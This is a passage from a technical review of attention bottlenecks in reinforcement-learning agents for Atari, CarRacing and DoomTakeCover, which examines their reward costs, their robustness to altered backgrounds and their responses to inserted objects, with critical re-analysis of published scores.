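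If the agent spread its attention evenly over the grid's 540 locations, each would get a weight of 1/540, so the features of a ball that occupies one location would make up about 0.2% of the answer. The position part of the answer would be an average over all locations, which is the same in every frame. The answer would therefore contain rough information about what was on the screen, but almost none about where it was. Attending to everything wouldn't make the agent equivalent to an unconstrained convolutional agent, because adding the locations together blurs the information from each one.

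*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) tested a design that avoids this sum. The design adds an attention module to a standard convolutional network for Atari, between the convolutional layers and the rest of the network. The module multiplies the features at each location by a positive weight and passes on the whole grid intact. The weights don't have to add up to 1. If all the module's parameters are zero, every location gets the same weight, ln 2 (about 0.69). The later layers can compensate by scaling their inputs back up, so the agent can learn to ignore the module.

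Of these experiments, the one by Nikulin and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test. They trained every design with PPO and the same default settings for 50 million steps, with five agents per design on each of six games, and tested each agent in 8,192 episodes. They call the basic design Sparse FLS, after "free-lunch saliency", because it is meant to produce attention maps without reducing reward. One variant adds the weighted locations together, as the query-based attention agent does. Another, Dense FLS, also adds them together but uses features that each cover a smaller area of the screen, which makes the maps sharper. The table gives the average scores in game points.

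| Game | No attention | Sparse FLS | Sparse FLS, summed | Dense FLS, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

Sparse FLS matched or beat the network without attention on five games and scored 5% less on Beam Rider. Its apparent success in Space Invaders could be due to a single agent. The full result is 9,359 ± 13,230, with the spread taken over all five agents' episodes, and four agents averaging about 2,700 points and one averaging about 36,000 would produce such a figure. But the overall finding that the module reduces reward little or not at all doesn't depend on this game.

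Summing the locations lowered the average score on all six games, by 11% in Ms. Pacman and up to about 52% in Beam Rider and Space Invaders, compared with the network without attention. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that the policy needs the positional information that the sum destroys, such as where the ball and paddle are in Breakout. They point out that Mott and colleagues append position numbers to the features before summing, but they didn't try this themselves.

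Network size is a competing explanation. Summing shrinks the input to the next layer, which cuts the number of weights from 1,836,710 to 263,846, and a smaller network may learn less in the same number of steps. But size can't explain every failure. Nikulin and colleagues also tested an earlier attention module that keeps the locations separate. The network with that module had 1,720,999 weights, slightly more than the one without attention. It scored only 583 in Beam Rider, so keeping the locations separate evidently doesn't guarantee a good score.

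They then restricted attention further by dividing the weights by their total, so that locations compete for a fixed amount of it. This version still kept the grid. Its average score fell from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms. Pacman and from 2,440 to 1,161 in Seaquest, changed little in Beam Rider and Breakout, and rose in Space Invaders, where the scores again varied enormously. Competition between locations may itself lower reward in some games.

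### Does a sharper map cost more reward?

Nikulin and colleagues describe a trade-off between their two main designs, in which Sparse FLS plays well but has coarse maps, while Dense FLS has crisp maps but plays worse. Their table suggests that the crisp maps are not the main reason for the lower reward. Dense FLS produces a much larger grid, so they had to sum over its locations to fit it in GPU memory. Compared with the Sparse variant that also sums, Dense FLS scored much lower in Beam Rider, slightly lower in Space Invaders and slightly higher in the other four games. Outside Beam Rider, then, adding the sum to Sparse FLS produces most of the same drop in reward.

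They tried to avoid the trade-off by moving the Sparse module to an earlier layer, where each feature covers a smaller area. This preserved the scores but made the maps less coherent. Placing a module after every convolutional layer also preserved the reward on most games, but it made the combined maps blurry.

Crisp maps also weren't consistently closer to where people look. Nikulin and colleagues compared the maps with recorded eye movements of human players, partly by averaging each map's values at the points where players looked. They rescaled each map to have an average of zero, so a map unrelated to human gaze should score about zero. Dense FLS scored 1.39 in Breakout, the highest of the designs tested, but −0.14 in Ms. Pacman and −0.23 in Space Invaders. Sparse FLS scored 0.51, 0.63 and 1.66 on the same games. An agent need not look where people do, so a low score doesn't prove that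 a map misrepresents the agent's attention.

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, tried to get accurate attention maps and high scores from one network, the Interpretable Feature Extractor. They argue that ordinary convolutional layers distort attention maps because neighbouring filters overlap. An object in the overlap contributes to several features, and enlarging the map to fit the screen can put the object's highlight in the wrong place. Their network starts with filters that don't overlap, so each feature corresponds to its own square of the image. It weights these features with a softmax, then passes the result through ordinary overlapping layers to prepare it for the policy.

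They added this network to a version of Rainbow, an algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each action, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each. The complete design had a mean score of 944% and a median of 157%, compared with 922% and 140% for the baseline. Judging by their sizes and the other rows, the results table has these means and medians under each other's headings. Using only the first stage gave 896% and 134%, so the non-overlapping filters may lower the score slightly, with the second stage making up the loss. A version with overlapping filters and attention had a mean of 955%, slightly higher than the complete design's, and a lower median of 146%.

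These differences are small, given that the averages are single figures with no reported spread. Some agents got stuck doing nothing, and Pham and Cangelosi ran several experiments on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge to get around this. They don't explain how they chose between the runs, and that choice could have affected the averages. The safest reading is that attention that keeps the grid in place caused no large loss of reward on average, which agrees with the results for Sparse FLS.

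Pham and Cangelosi also report that their agent outperformed the query-based attention agent on six games, with a mean of 1,970% against 1,797%. This comparison is weak. The older agent's figures match the scores that Mott and colleagues published in 2019, so the two agents differ in learning algorithm, encoder and amount of training. Pham and Cangelosi say they limited the comparison because there was no public code and training for 200 million frames takes a lot of computation. The query-based attention agent had beaten the human player on all six games, so the comparison leaves out the games on which it collapsed.

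Designs that lose little reward may also constrain the policy less. If every location reaches the later layers in its original place, those layers can in principle amplify a feature that the attention module has given a low weight. The attention map shows what the module emphasises, but it is a weaker limit on what the policy can use than a map whose weights control a sum. None of these experiments measured how much the policies relied on locations with low weights.

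### AttentionAgent's scores

AttentionAgent, at the opposite extreme, keeps only ten positions and discards all the content. Tang and colleagues found no loss of reward on their two tasks. They compared it with a world model, a network that learns to compress images and predict what comes next, with a small controller that acts on the compressed description. In CarRacing, AttentionAgent averaged 914 ± 15 points, the world model 906 ± 21 and the PPO agent 865 ± 159. In DoomTakeCover, AttentionAgent averaged 1,125 ± 589 and the world model 1,092 ± 556.

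AttentionAgent has 3,667 weights, of which 1,184 are used to select patches and 2,483 belong to the controller. The world model has 4,733,485. Tang and colleagues didn't test AttentionAgent without its bottleneck, so the scores compare entire systems.

The leads over the world model are too small to establish that AttentionAgent is better. In DoomTakeCover, the standard deviation of 589 over 100 episodes gives a standard error of about 59 points, so a difference of 33 could easily be due to chance. In CarRacing, the standard errors are only about 2 points, so the lead of 8 is probably real for these two trained agents, but another training run could easily reverse it. When Tang and colleagues ran the released code of a third competitor, which used a genetic algorithm, it scored 859 instead of the published 903.

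The scores show that twenty coordinates contain enough information to drive around the track. CarRacing suits this design because a few points along the edge of the road largely determine how to steer. Tang and colleagues caution that positions alone may not be enough for more complex tasks. The selection method also matters, since the follow-up agent in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, which uses a different attention layer, scored lower in CarRacing.

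Results from the track with random noise in place of the grass suggest that a bottleneck can be too narrow. Tang and colleagues trained agents on this track that kept 5, 10 or 20 patches, and these scored 452 ± 210, 577 ± 243 and 660 ± 259. The controller had only patches of noise to steer by, so receiving more of them probably helped it locate where the noise ended. The experiment is a rare direct test of a bottleneck's width because it changed only the number of patches.

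### Which tasks lose reward?

The experiments fit the idea that a bottleneck lowers reward when it removes information about where things are, and has little effect on it when a few positions are enough or the whole grid gets through. This would explain why summing hurt the agents of Nikulin and colleagues while AttentionAgent, which passes only positions, did well. It also fits the results in Enduro and Space Invaders, two of the games that the studies have in common. Summing without position numbers halved the scores in both, whereas the query-based attention agent, which has position numbers, tied with the feedforward baseline in Enduro and beat it in Space Invaders.

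But this account doesn't predict the collapses in Chopper Command, Battle Zone, Kangaroo and Tennis, where the query-based attention agent had the same position numbers. These games also share no obvious visual feature that sets them apart from the games where the agent did well. For example, Chopper Command is a side-scrolling shooter much like Defender, and in Defender the agent beat the feedforward baseline by 3523.9% to 2835.5%.

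The attention maps don't settle the matter either. On their project page, *pay attention to windows*, Pham and Cangelosi describe the agent's maps for Chopper Command, Boxing and Crazy Climber as almost random. For Chopper Command, that could mean the agent never learned where to look, but it scored 743.6% on Boxing and 643.9% on Crazy Climber.

Supplying the selection from outside separates the effect of restricting the image from the difficulty of learning what to select. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masked an Atari agent's input to emphasise objects relevant to human players' decisions. The masked agent beat the same agent without a mask in Enduro, Freeway and Ms. Pacman, matched it in Space Invaders, and did slightly worse in Seaquest and River Raid. An inverted mask, used as a control, did worse on most games and almost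 prevented learning in Seaquest, but in Freeway it was about as good as no mask. So a sensible selection can speed up learning, though even one based on human play slightly reduces performance in some games.

No study has yet compared the query-based attention agent with a version that has the same encoder, memory and training but no bottleneck. Such a test would be most informative in the games with the most extreme results, such as Chopper Command, Battle Zone, Amidar and Seaquest, and would need at least five training runs of each version. The version without a bottleneck would also have to be kept to about the same number of weights as the attention agent, because passing the whole grid to the policy makes the next layer much larger. If the version without a bottleneck consistently scored well in Chopper Command while the attention agent consistently failed, the bottleneck would be the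 cause of the collapse. If the attention agent succeeded in some runs, the 2019 result would be better explained by unreliable training than by attention.

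## Do these agents keep working when colours and backgrounds change?

The main evidence that an attention bottleneck protects an agent from irrelevant visual changes comes from zero-shot tests of AttentionAgent in 2020. Tang and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary versions of CarRacing and DoomTakeCover, then tested them in three visually altered versions of each, with 100 episodes per version. They chose changes that left the task the same and hid nothing the agent needed. AttentionAgent kept most of its score in all six tests, but it failed completely in other tests with busier backgrounds.

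### Three changes to CarRacing

At the start of each episode in the colour test, Tang and colleagues drew two random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2. They added one number to the red, green and blue values of the road, which run from 0 to 1, and the other to those of the grass. Because all three values changed by the same amount, the road and grass became lighter or darker, but the grass stayed green.

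The side-bar test covered the left and right edges of an 800 by 1,000 pixel window with black bars, each 75 pixels wide. The blob test added a red blob at a fixed position ahead and to the right of the car, where it would hide little of the road because the car drives anticlockwise.

The table gives average scores over 100 episodes, with the standard deviation across episodes.

| Agent | Original | Colour shift | Side bars | Red blob |
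|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |

AttentionAgent kept 95% of its score after the colour shift and 98% with either the side bars or the blob. The PPO agent kept 58% after the colour shift and 71% with the side bars, but 99% with the blob. The genetic-algorithm agent also kept 97% with the blob. The blob test therefore shows no advantage for attention over these two agents in keeping the original score. AttentionAgent still scored highest in that test because it started from a higher score.

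The blob was still a reasonable challenge for AttentionAgent. The agent's highest-ranked patches in CarRacing contain the red and white markers at the turns, so a red object could have taken votes from them. Given the score of 898, this probably happened rarely or did little harm.

The large standard deviations in the colour test suggest that the PPO agent's score fell more in some episodes than in others. If it had scored 900 in 58% of the episodes and −40 in the rest, its average would be 505 and its standard deviation 464, as reported, so it may have driven normally in more than half of the colour schemes and failed completely in the others. AttentionAgent's result would fit a milder pattern, in which it lost 300 points in about one episode in six and none in the rest. Other patterns could produce the same figures. Plotting each agent's score against the size of the colour shift would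 show where it starts to fail.

The world model scored lowest with the bars and the blob, even though its controller also receives only a compact description of each image. Tang and colleagues point out that its encoder learned to reconstruct whole images, so the description probably includes details that don't matter for driving, and an unfamiliar object can then distort it. The PPO and genetic-algorithm agents learned their visual features from reward, and both handled these changes better. A narrow channel to the policy is evidently not enough to make an agent robust if its encoder's training favours keeping irrelevant details.

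### Three changes to DoomTakeCover

In DoomTakeCover, Tang and colleagues raised the walls, changed the floor texture, or placed a blue blob containing text near the top of the screen. They compared AttentionAgent only with the world model, because the PPO agent performed poorly even in the unmodified room.

| Agent | Original | Higher walls | Floor texture | Hovering text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
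| AttentionAgent | 1,125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1,120 ± 613 | 1,035 ± 627 |
| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |

The world model lost about three quarters of its score in every test. The standard deviation of its scores fell from 564 to between 63 and 104, which means the agent died early in nearly every episode.

AttentionAgent's scores vary so much between episodes that 100 episodes are too few to detect small losses. The difference between two 100-episode averages has a standard error of 80 to 90 points. The drop of 191 points with higher walls is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The drops of 5 points with the new floor and 90 with the text could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with true losses of up to about 15% with the new floor and 23% with the text.

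Pinto and Tavares suspect that AttentionAgent survives partly by moving rhythmically from side to side, so these results are also harder to attribute to attention than those in CarRacing.

### Is attention responsible for the difference?

AttentionAgent's small size, evolutionary training and use of a controller that receives only positions could also explain its robustness. The choice of competitors is another problem. For the world model and the genetic algorithm, Tang and colleagues used released code, with pretrained models where available. For PPO, they searched online forums and GitHub, found four attempts at CarRacing, and used the better of two PPO solutions, both of which scored above 800 but below the 900 needed to solve the task. PPO agents with better tuning, or with training aimed at robustness, might have done better.

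They also tested a single trained agent of each kind, which matters because agents trained in the same way can come to rely on different colours. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an experiment with 100 agents trained against a black background. Each agent was then tested on 1,000 levels in 14 set-ups, including choices between a coloured line and a yellow gem. The paper suggests that the agents' preferences depended mainly on which colour channel (red, green or blue) they happened to learn from, and notes that retraining alone can change how an agent misgeneralizes.

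If PPO agents in CarRacing vary in the same way, one might lose the road when the grass gets darker while another with identical settings keeps driving. AttentionAgent's selection step also uses colour values, so another training run might have produced a version less tolerant of colour changes. The scores of 866 and 505 come from two particular agents, which may not be typical.

The choice of changes also favours AttentionAgent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't alter the objects the agent attends to, and that it might do as badly as other agents, or worse, if those objects changed. The colour test came closest to altering them, since it changed the brightness of the road. But they describe changes only to the road and grass, so the red and white turn markers presumably looked the same as in training. A harder test would recolour only the markers.

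### Why noise defeats the selection step

AttentionAgent failed when Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with online videos, including one of a cat. It scored −58 ± 12 when they used random noise instead. An agent loses 100 points to the time penalty over a full episode of 1,000 steps, so −58 corresponds to visiting only about 4% of the track. The small standard deviation shows that the agent failed consistently.

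The voting system helps explain why noise is much harder to ignore than darker grass. Patches of plain grass look alike, so they get similar numbers of votes, which are close to zero in the original environment. Patches of noise all differ, so some will get unusually many votes by chance. Suppose noise fills 400 of the 529 patches, and the votes for these patches follow a bell curve. The noise patch with the tenth most votes would then be about two standard deviations above the noise average, and a road patch would need more votes than that to be selected. Noise could therefore fill all ten places even if a typical patch of noise got fewer votes than the road.

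New agents trained on the noisy track didn't learn to select the road. They seem to have steered by comparing the number of selected patches on each side of the screen, and they scored 452, 577 and 660 with 5, 10 and 20 patches respectively.

This method gets more accurate with more patches, as an opinion poll does with more people. Suppose the selected patches land at random on the noise, half of which lies to the left of the road. With K patches, the share that lands on the left has a standard error of √(0.25/K), which is 0.22 for 5 patches, 0.16 for 10 and 0.11 for 20. Each doubling of K divides the error by about 1.4, and the improvement shrinks by the same factor each time.

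The score rose by 125 points when the number of patches increased from 5 to 10. If the score improved in proportion to the accuracy of the estimate, it would rise by another 88 points from 10 to 20 patches, and it actually rose by 83. The close match may be a coincidence, because the scores varied by more than 200 points between episodes and probably come from one agent per setting. But the general pattern fits, and Tang and colleagues report that performance also increased with as many as 30 patches.

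Pinto and Tavares's 2025 work with similar agents suggests one reason why training didn't correct the selection. They found that evolution tends to get stuck because the controller adapts to whatever the selection step currently picks out. Changing the selection then disrupts the controller, even if the new selection would eventually allow a better policy. On the noisy track, a controller that had learned to steer by noise would probably do worse at first if the selection step switched to the road.

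### A second attention layer

In 2021, *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* introduced AttentionNeuron, a layer that processes the image before AttentionAgent selects anything. The layer was designed to help agents cope with shuffled inputs, such as an image cut into squares and rearranged. It also made AttentionAgent much more tolerant of new backgrounds.

AttentionNeuron takes four consecutive greyscale frames and cuts them into 256 non-overlapping patches. Each patch gets a key, computed from the differences between consecutive frames and the agent's previous action, and a value, computed from its pixels. The layer then compares the keys with 1,024 fixed queries and produces a weighted sum of the values for each query. The output is permutation invariant, meaning that shuffling the patches doesn't change it, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. AttentionAgent's usual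 voting step then treats the 1,024 sums as a 32 by 32 image, selects ten cells, and passes their positions to the controller.

*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* reports tests in which four pictures replaced the grass. One came from the arcade game The King of Fighters (KOF), one showed Mount Fuji, one was in the style of ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints), and the last is labelled "DS". The table also includes NetRand, a training technique discussed below. Each score is again an average over 100 episodes.

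| Agent | Original | KOF | Mount Fuji | Ukiyo-e | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| AttentionNeuron + AttentionAgent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand + AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |

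AttentionAgent alone failed on every new background. With AttentionNeuron, it kept about 80% of its score on KOF and ukiyo-e, 63% on Mount Fuji and 21% on DS. The paper calls most of these drops mild, but that understates the 37% drop on Mount Fuji. The added layer also lowered the score on the original track by 100 points. The paper attributes this to the time the agent needs at the start of each episode to work out what each input represents, since the inputs could arrive in any order.

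The paper suggests that the new layer learned to remove information that doesn't matter for the task. But AttentionNeuron also changes how the agent processes images in ways that could help without any such learning:

- The greyscale frames contain no differences in hue, so a picture can distract the agent only through its patterns of light and dark.
- The layer rescales each patch to a standard mean and spread. If every pixel in a patch gets brighter by the same amount, the mean rises by that amount too, and the change cancels out. AttentionAgent's voting has no such protection.
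- The keys depend on the differences between frames. If a background picture stays in place on the screen while the car moves, subtracting one frame from the next removes it from the keys, and it can't attract attention. The values would still contain it, so it could still leak into the output.

The amount of training may also differ. The agent with AttentionNeuron trained for 4,000 rounds of evolution, while Pinto and Tavares report 2,000 for the original AttentionAgent. Researchers could test which of these differences matters by giving AttentionAgent greyscale frames, rescaled patches and frame differences one at a time, without the extra attention layer.

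AttentionNeuron makes the agent more robust but also harder to interpret. AttentionAgent selects patches of the screen, which a viewer can see directly. With the new layer, it selects cells of a learned grid. Each cell can combine content from all over the screen, so the selection gives a weaker guarantee about what the policy could use. To make an attention map for this agent, *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* traces each of the 1,024 queries back to the patch with the highest weight, which typically highlights 10 to 20 patches. The map leaves out patches with lower weights, although they also contribute to the grid.

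### What input randomisation can do

The results for NetRand (network randomization) show how much the robustness of the same bottleneck can depend on training. The technique, developed by Kimin Lee and colleagues in 2019, passes training images through a convolutional layer whose random weights are repeatedly redrawn. This changes the colours and textures but preserves the layout of the scene, so an agent can't rely on the road or grass having a particular look.

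AttentionAgent and its combination with NetRand use the same hard attention and evolutionary training. Adding NetRand raised the score on Mount Fuji from −57 to 709 and on ukiyo-e from −107 to 656, while lowering it by only 16 points on the original track. So an agent that selects ten positions can cope with a new background, but the selection alone doesn't ensure that it will. The combined agent still failed on KOF and did poorly on DS.

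The table also gives a rough idea of what attention adds to randomisation. NetRand alone scored only 480 on the original track, but it kept 74% of this score on Mount Fuji and exceeded it on ukiyo-e. NetRand combined with attention kept 80% of its original score on Mount Fuji and 74% on ukiyo-e. On these two backgrounds, attention seems to have raised scores overall without clearly increasing the share kept when the background changed. On DS, however, the combination scored 122, while NetRand alone scored below zero.

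AttentionNeuron's lead over the NetRand combination depends on one background, KOF. Across all four backgrounds, the agent with AttentionNeuron averaged 495 and the combination averaged 359. Without KOF, the combination leads by 496 to 445. Four backgrounds are too few to tell which agent would do better on new ones, but the results do show that a training technique with no permutation-invariant layer can achieve much of the same improvement.

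### Later tests

*Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World* (Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues, 2022) is the most extensive independent test of AttentionAgent. It adapted the design to a different task, navigating mazes in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment. Agents earned 10 points for reaching a goal and 1 for each apple they collected. The researchers trained agents in one maze, then tested them in others with different sizes, colours and textures, using 200 trials per agent and maze.

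The agents could still navigate mazes that looked different from their training maze. But every agent in the study had an attention bottleneck, so the results don't show whether the bottleneck helped. The mazes also differed in layout, so it is hard to tell how much of any drop in performance came from the new colours and textures.

Agents that received depth measurements as well as images were less distracted by patterns on the walls and by the score panel. Among agents trained in the easier maze, those given greyscale images and depth transferred better to harder mazes than those given colour images and depth. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that removing colour makes images from different mazes more alike. The better transfer supports the idea that greyscale input accounts for some of AttentionNeuron's success.

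They also found that selecting fewer patches led to higher scores in training but worse transfer to other mazes, which they interpret as overfitting. This suggests that a bottleneck doesn't protect agents simply by letting less of the image through, since a narrower one should then have transferred better. The agents on CarRacing's noisy track also did better with more patches, though the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of background.

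Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 colour, side-bar and blob tests with several training runs per agent, although Tang and Ha released the modified tracks as a test suite called CarRacingExtension. In 2025, Pinto and Tavares retrained AttentionAgent, using about an eighth of the original number of training episodes for CarRacing. It scored 889 in CarRacing and 959 in DoomTakeCover, so its performance in the ordinary environments is largely reproducible, but they didn't test it in modified ones.

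*Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) adds a nonlinear step to the way AttentionNeuron calculates its keys. After 800 rounds of evolution in CarRacing, the modified version scored 827 ± 34, compared with 383 ± 184 for the original design. The researchers conclude that their change improves out-of-domain generalization, but they report scores only for the original task, not for new backgrounds. Long training times may be one reason for the lack of replications. On their single workstation, the original design took 73 days to train for CarRacing, and their faster version took 25.

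## What happens when an unfamiliar object or situation appears?

Changing the colour of the grass tests only whether an agent can ignore something irrelevant. A new object is harder to handle, because it could be scenery, which the agent should ignore, or an enemy, which it should respond to. An agent could pass a test with only new scenery by ignoring everything new, or a test with only new enemies by shooting at everything new. To show that an agent can tell the difference, researchers would have to insert both kinds of object and compare how often it responds to each, but most studies have inserted only one kind.

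### A fish in the wrong place

Mott and colleagues tested how the query-based attention agent responds to a relevant object in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish. Because enemies follow a regular pattern, an agent could do well by memorising when to turn and fire. They therefore pasted in a fish coming from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The fish appeared only in the images the agent received, not in the game itself, so shots couldn't destroy it.

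The agent attended to the pasted fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish was still there, so the agent turned back and fired again. Mott and colleagues conclude that the agent responds to new information instead of repeating fixed patterns. The second shot further supports this conclusion, because a memorised sequence is unlikely to match the fish's position twice.

A plausible explanation is that the agent computes the keys with the same filters at every location, so a "what" query that has learned to find fish in their usual places should also find one somewhere new. But only the time and place were unfamiliar, so the test doesn't show how the agent would respond to an enemy it had never seen.

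It also doesn't show that the bottleneck caused the agent to fire at the fish. An unconstrained convolutional agent also applies its filters across the whole image, so it might have fired too. Mott and colleagues didn't report the same test on such an agent. Their feedforward baseline would have been a poor control because it played Seaquest badly, so if it hadn't fired, the reason might have had nothing to do with the fish being new. Space Invaders would allow a fairer comparison because both agents played it well.

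The demonstration also doesn't show how often the agent responds, because it describes a single sequence of frames and gives no success rate. The researchers didn't paste in a harmless object, such as a piece of scenery, to check that the agent wouldn't fire at it. Although the attention map highlighted the fish, information about it could also have reached the policy through neighbouring locations. Setting the attention weights around the fish to zero would test this, because if the agent still fired, the highlighted weights wouldn't be the only route.

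### A second road and a cat

AttentionAgent responded to a pasted object in a similar way, but with a worse result. Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real one in CarRacing and changed the blue value of its colour. The agent selected patches on the fake lane, then crossed over and drove on it.

The fish and the fake lane are both images of things that earned reward in training, and in each case the agent treated the image as if it were real. Firing at the fish looks like good generalization because a real fish would have been worth shooting, but driving on the fake lane looks like a failure because the real road was still available. Both behaviours may rely on much the same ability to recognise a familiar pattern in a new place.

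AttentionAgent's voting rule makes it especially prone to this mistake. Within a frame, patches differ in votes only because their queries differ, and a query depends on a patch's colours but not its position. Patches with identical pixels therefore receive the same number of votes, so an exact copy of the road would tie with the original. The altered blue value breaks the tie, and even a small lead can decide which patches are selected. If ten patches on the real lane had 12 votes each and ten on the fake lane had 12.1, the agent would select only the ten on the fake lane. Soft attention would respond more gradually, since a 0.1 difference in logits between two locations splits their combined weight 52% to 48%.

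In this hard case of displaced attention, the road hasn't changed, but the agent attends to something else instead. The controller can't easily correct the error because it receives only coordinates, and coordinates along a fake lane look like coordinates along a road. It also never had to choose between two lanes in training. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the agent's ability to generalize comes from attending to the right thing rather than from logical reasoning. They note that most human drivers wouldn't move into the opposite lane.

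When a video of a cat replaced the grass, the agent attended to the cat instead of the road and stopped. Tang and colleagues mention the cat's white belly, which suggests that the white fur may have drawn the agent's attention by producing queries similar to those of the red and white turn markers.

The resemblance needn't be obvious to a person. A linear formula reduces each patch's 147 colour values to a query of four numbers, so the colours can change in at least 143 independent directions without affecting the query. Many patches that look nothing like a road marker will therefore have the same query as one.

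But the cat wasn't the only new thing in the image, so the agent may have failed for the same reason it failed with random noise. Pasting a white cat and then a black cat onto ordinary grass would separate the effect of the cat's colour from that of the new background.

The red blob may have done little harm because it lacks the markers' red and white pattern. It also stayed in the same position relative to the car, so even if the agent had selected one or two of its patches, the controller would have received nearly the same wrong coordinates at every step. That may be less disruptive than coordinates that move like a road. Counting the votes for the blob's patches would show whether the agent left them out or selected them with little effect on its driving.

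An agent can keep paying some attention to an unrewarded object that looks like a rewarded one, even after training with both. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents trained on a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. They concentrated on the rewarded ball but continued to attend to the other one. In tests of 20 trained agents per version of the game, those trained with the unrewarded ball still engaged with it.

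### High scores from memorised positions

An agent can also fail by carrying on as if nothing had changed. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) built an attention-based Atari agent called i-DQN (interpretable deep Q-network) and found that it seemed to have memorised parts of its training. Like other Q-networks, i-DQN estimates the future reward of each action and normally picks the one with the highest estimate.

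The attention in i-DQN compares the whole screen with stored keys rather than selecting parts of the image. Convolutional layers and a final fully connected layer turn the screen into a list of 256 numbers, h. For each action, the network stores 20 keys of the same length, each paired with a fixed value between −25 and 25. It compares h with the keys, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses the weighted average of the 20 values as the estimate for that action. If a key with the value 25 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with the value 5 gets 0.2, the estimate is 21. The weights show which stored situation the current screen resembles, but not where on the screen the agent is looking.

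After 10 million frames of training, i-DQN outscored the researchers' own implementation of Double DQN, a standard Q-network, on all eight games tested. Averaged over three training runs, it scored 6,132 points to 2,251 in Ms. Pacman and 979 to 563 in Space Invaders. On five games it also beat the published final scores of three other methods designed to improve exploration, which had trained for longer. These leads don't show that attention helped, because i-DQN also explored differently, favouring actions with uncertain value estimates.

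A decoder network let Annasamy and Sycara turn the keys back into images. In Ms. Pacman, the keys with a value of 25 produced yellow blobs in many different places, which the researchers took to be remembered positions of the player's character. That suggested the agent was choosing moves by matching its position to ones it had seen in training. They created new situations by hand to test this idea:

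- In Ms. Pacman, they added a pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. Pellets are worth points, but the agent didn't collect it and continued with the same moves. Its attention weights showed high confidence at first, so its features may not have registered the pellet at all.
- In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to shoot from the far left, which cleared a triangular formation of enemies. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, it still shot from the left and failed to clear them.

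Annasamy and Sycara also merged several Ms. Pacman frames into one screen that could not occur in the game, by taking the brightest value of each pixel. The network's weights strongly highlighted four actions at once. They suggest that the keys respond to the character's position in separate regions of the maze, without representing how objects relate to each other.

None of these tests has a score or a failure rate, but the researchers did measure how well the reconstructed images explained the agent's choices. They picked actions by comparing each screen directly with the images decoded from the keys, then checked how often these actions matched the agent's. The best agreement was 31%, compared with about 11% for random choice among nine actions. They would have considered 80–90% agreement strong evidence of memorisation. They think an imperfect decoder may explain part of the shortfall,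 but the result could also mean that memorised positions account for only some of the agent's behaviour.

The Space Invaders failure may also reflect too little training. The agent scored 979, less than half the lowest published score in the comparison (2,146). Lack of training is a less convincing explanation in Ms. Pacman, where i-DQN scored well. It's also unclear whether attention causes these failures, since the supplement shows a similar one in Ms. Pacman for the plain Double DQN.

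The difference between the ignored pellet and the fish in Seaquest may come from how the agents represent position. The fully connected layer in i-DQN has separate weights for each location, so learning about a pellet in one corner doesn't automatically help with a pellet in another. The query-based attention agent applies the same key filters at every location. This could give spatial attention an advantage with familiar objects in new places, but the two studies used different games and training methods. Running the pellet test on both agents would compare them directly.

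### Training the gaze with good and bad outcomes

An agent that attends to whatever resembles a useful object needs a training signal that separates the object from its lookalikes. In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) derived such a signal from differences in return for agents that control a simulated robot arm using camera images.

The agent's gaze is a single oval region that fades towards the edges. Five numbers describe it, two for the position of its centre and three for its width, height and tilt. A small network computes these numbers from the whole grid of image features. The agent multiplies the features at each location by the strength of the gaze there and passes on the weighted grid. The strength follows a bell curve, so it is about 14% of its peak at two standard deviations from the centre and about 1% at three.

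Ordinary reinforcement learning can train the gaze, but Lee and colleagues added a second objective. They take a stored scene as an anchor and find the 16 stored scenes with the most similar features. From these they choose one that led to a higher return than the anchor and one that led to a lower return. After applying the gaze to all three, they calculate

loss = max(0, D(anchor, better) − D(anchor, worse) + 0.5),

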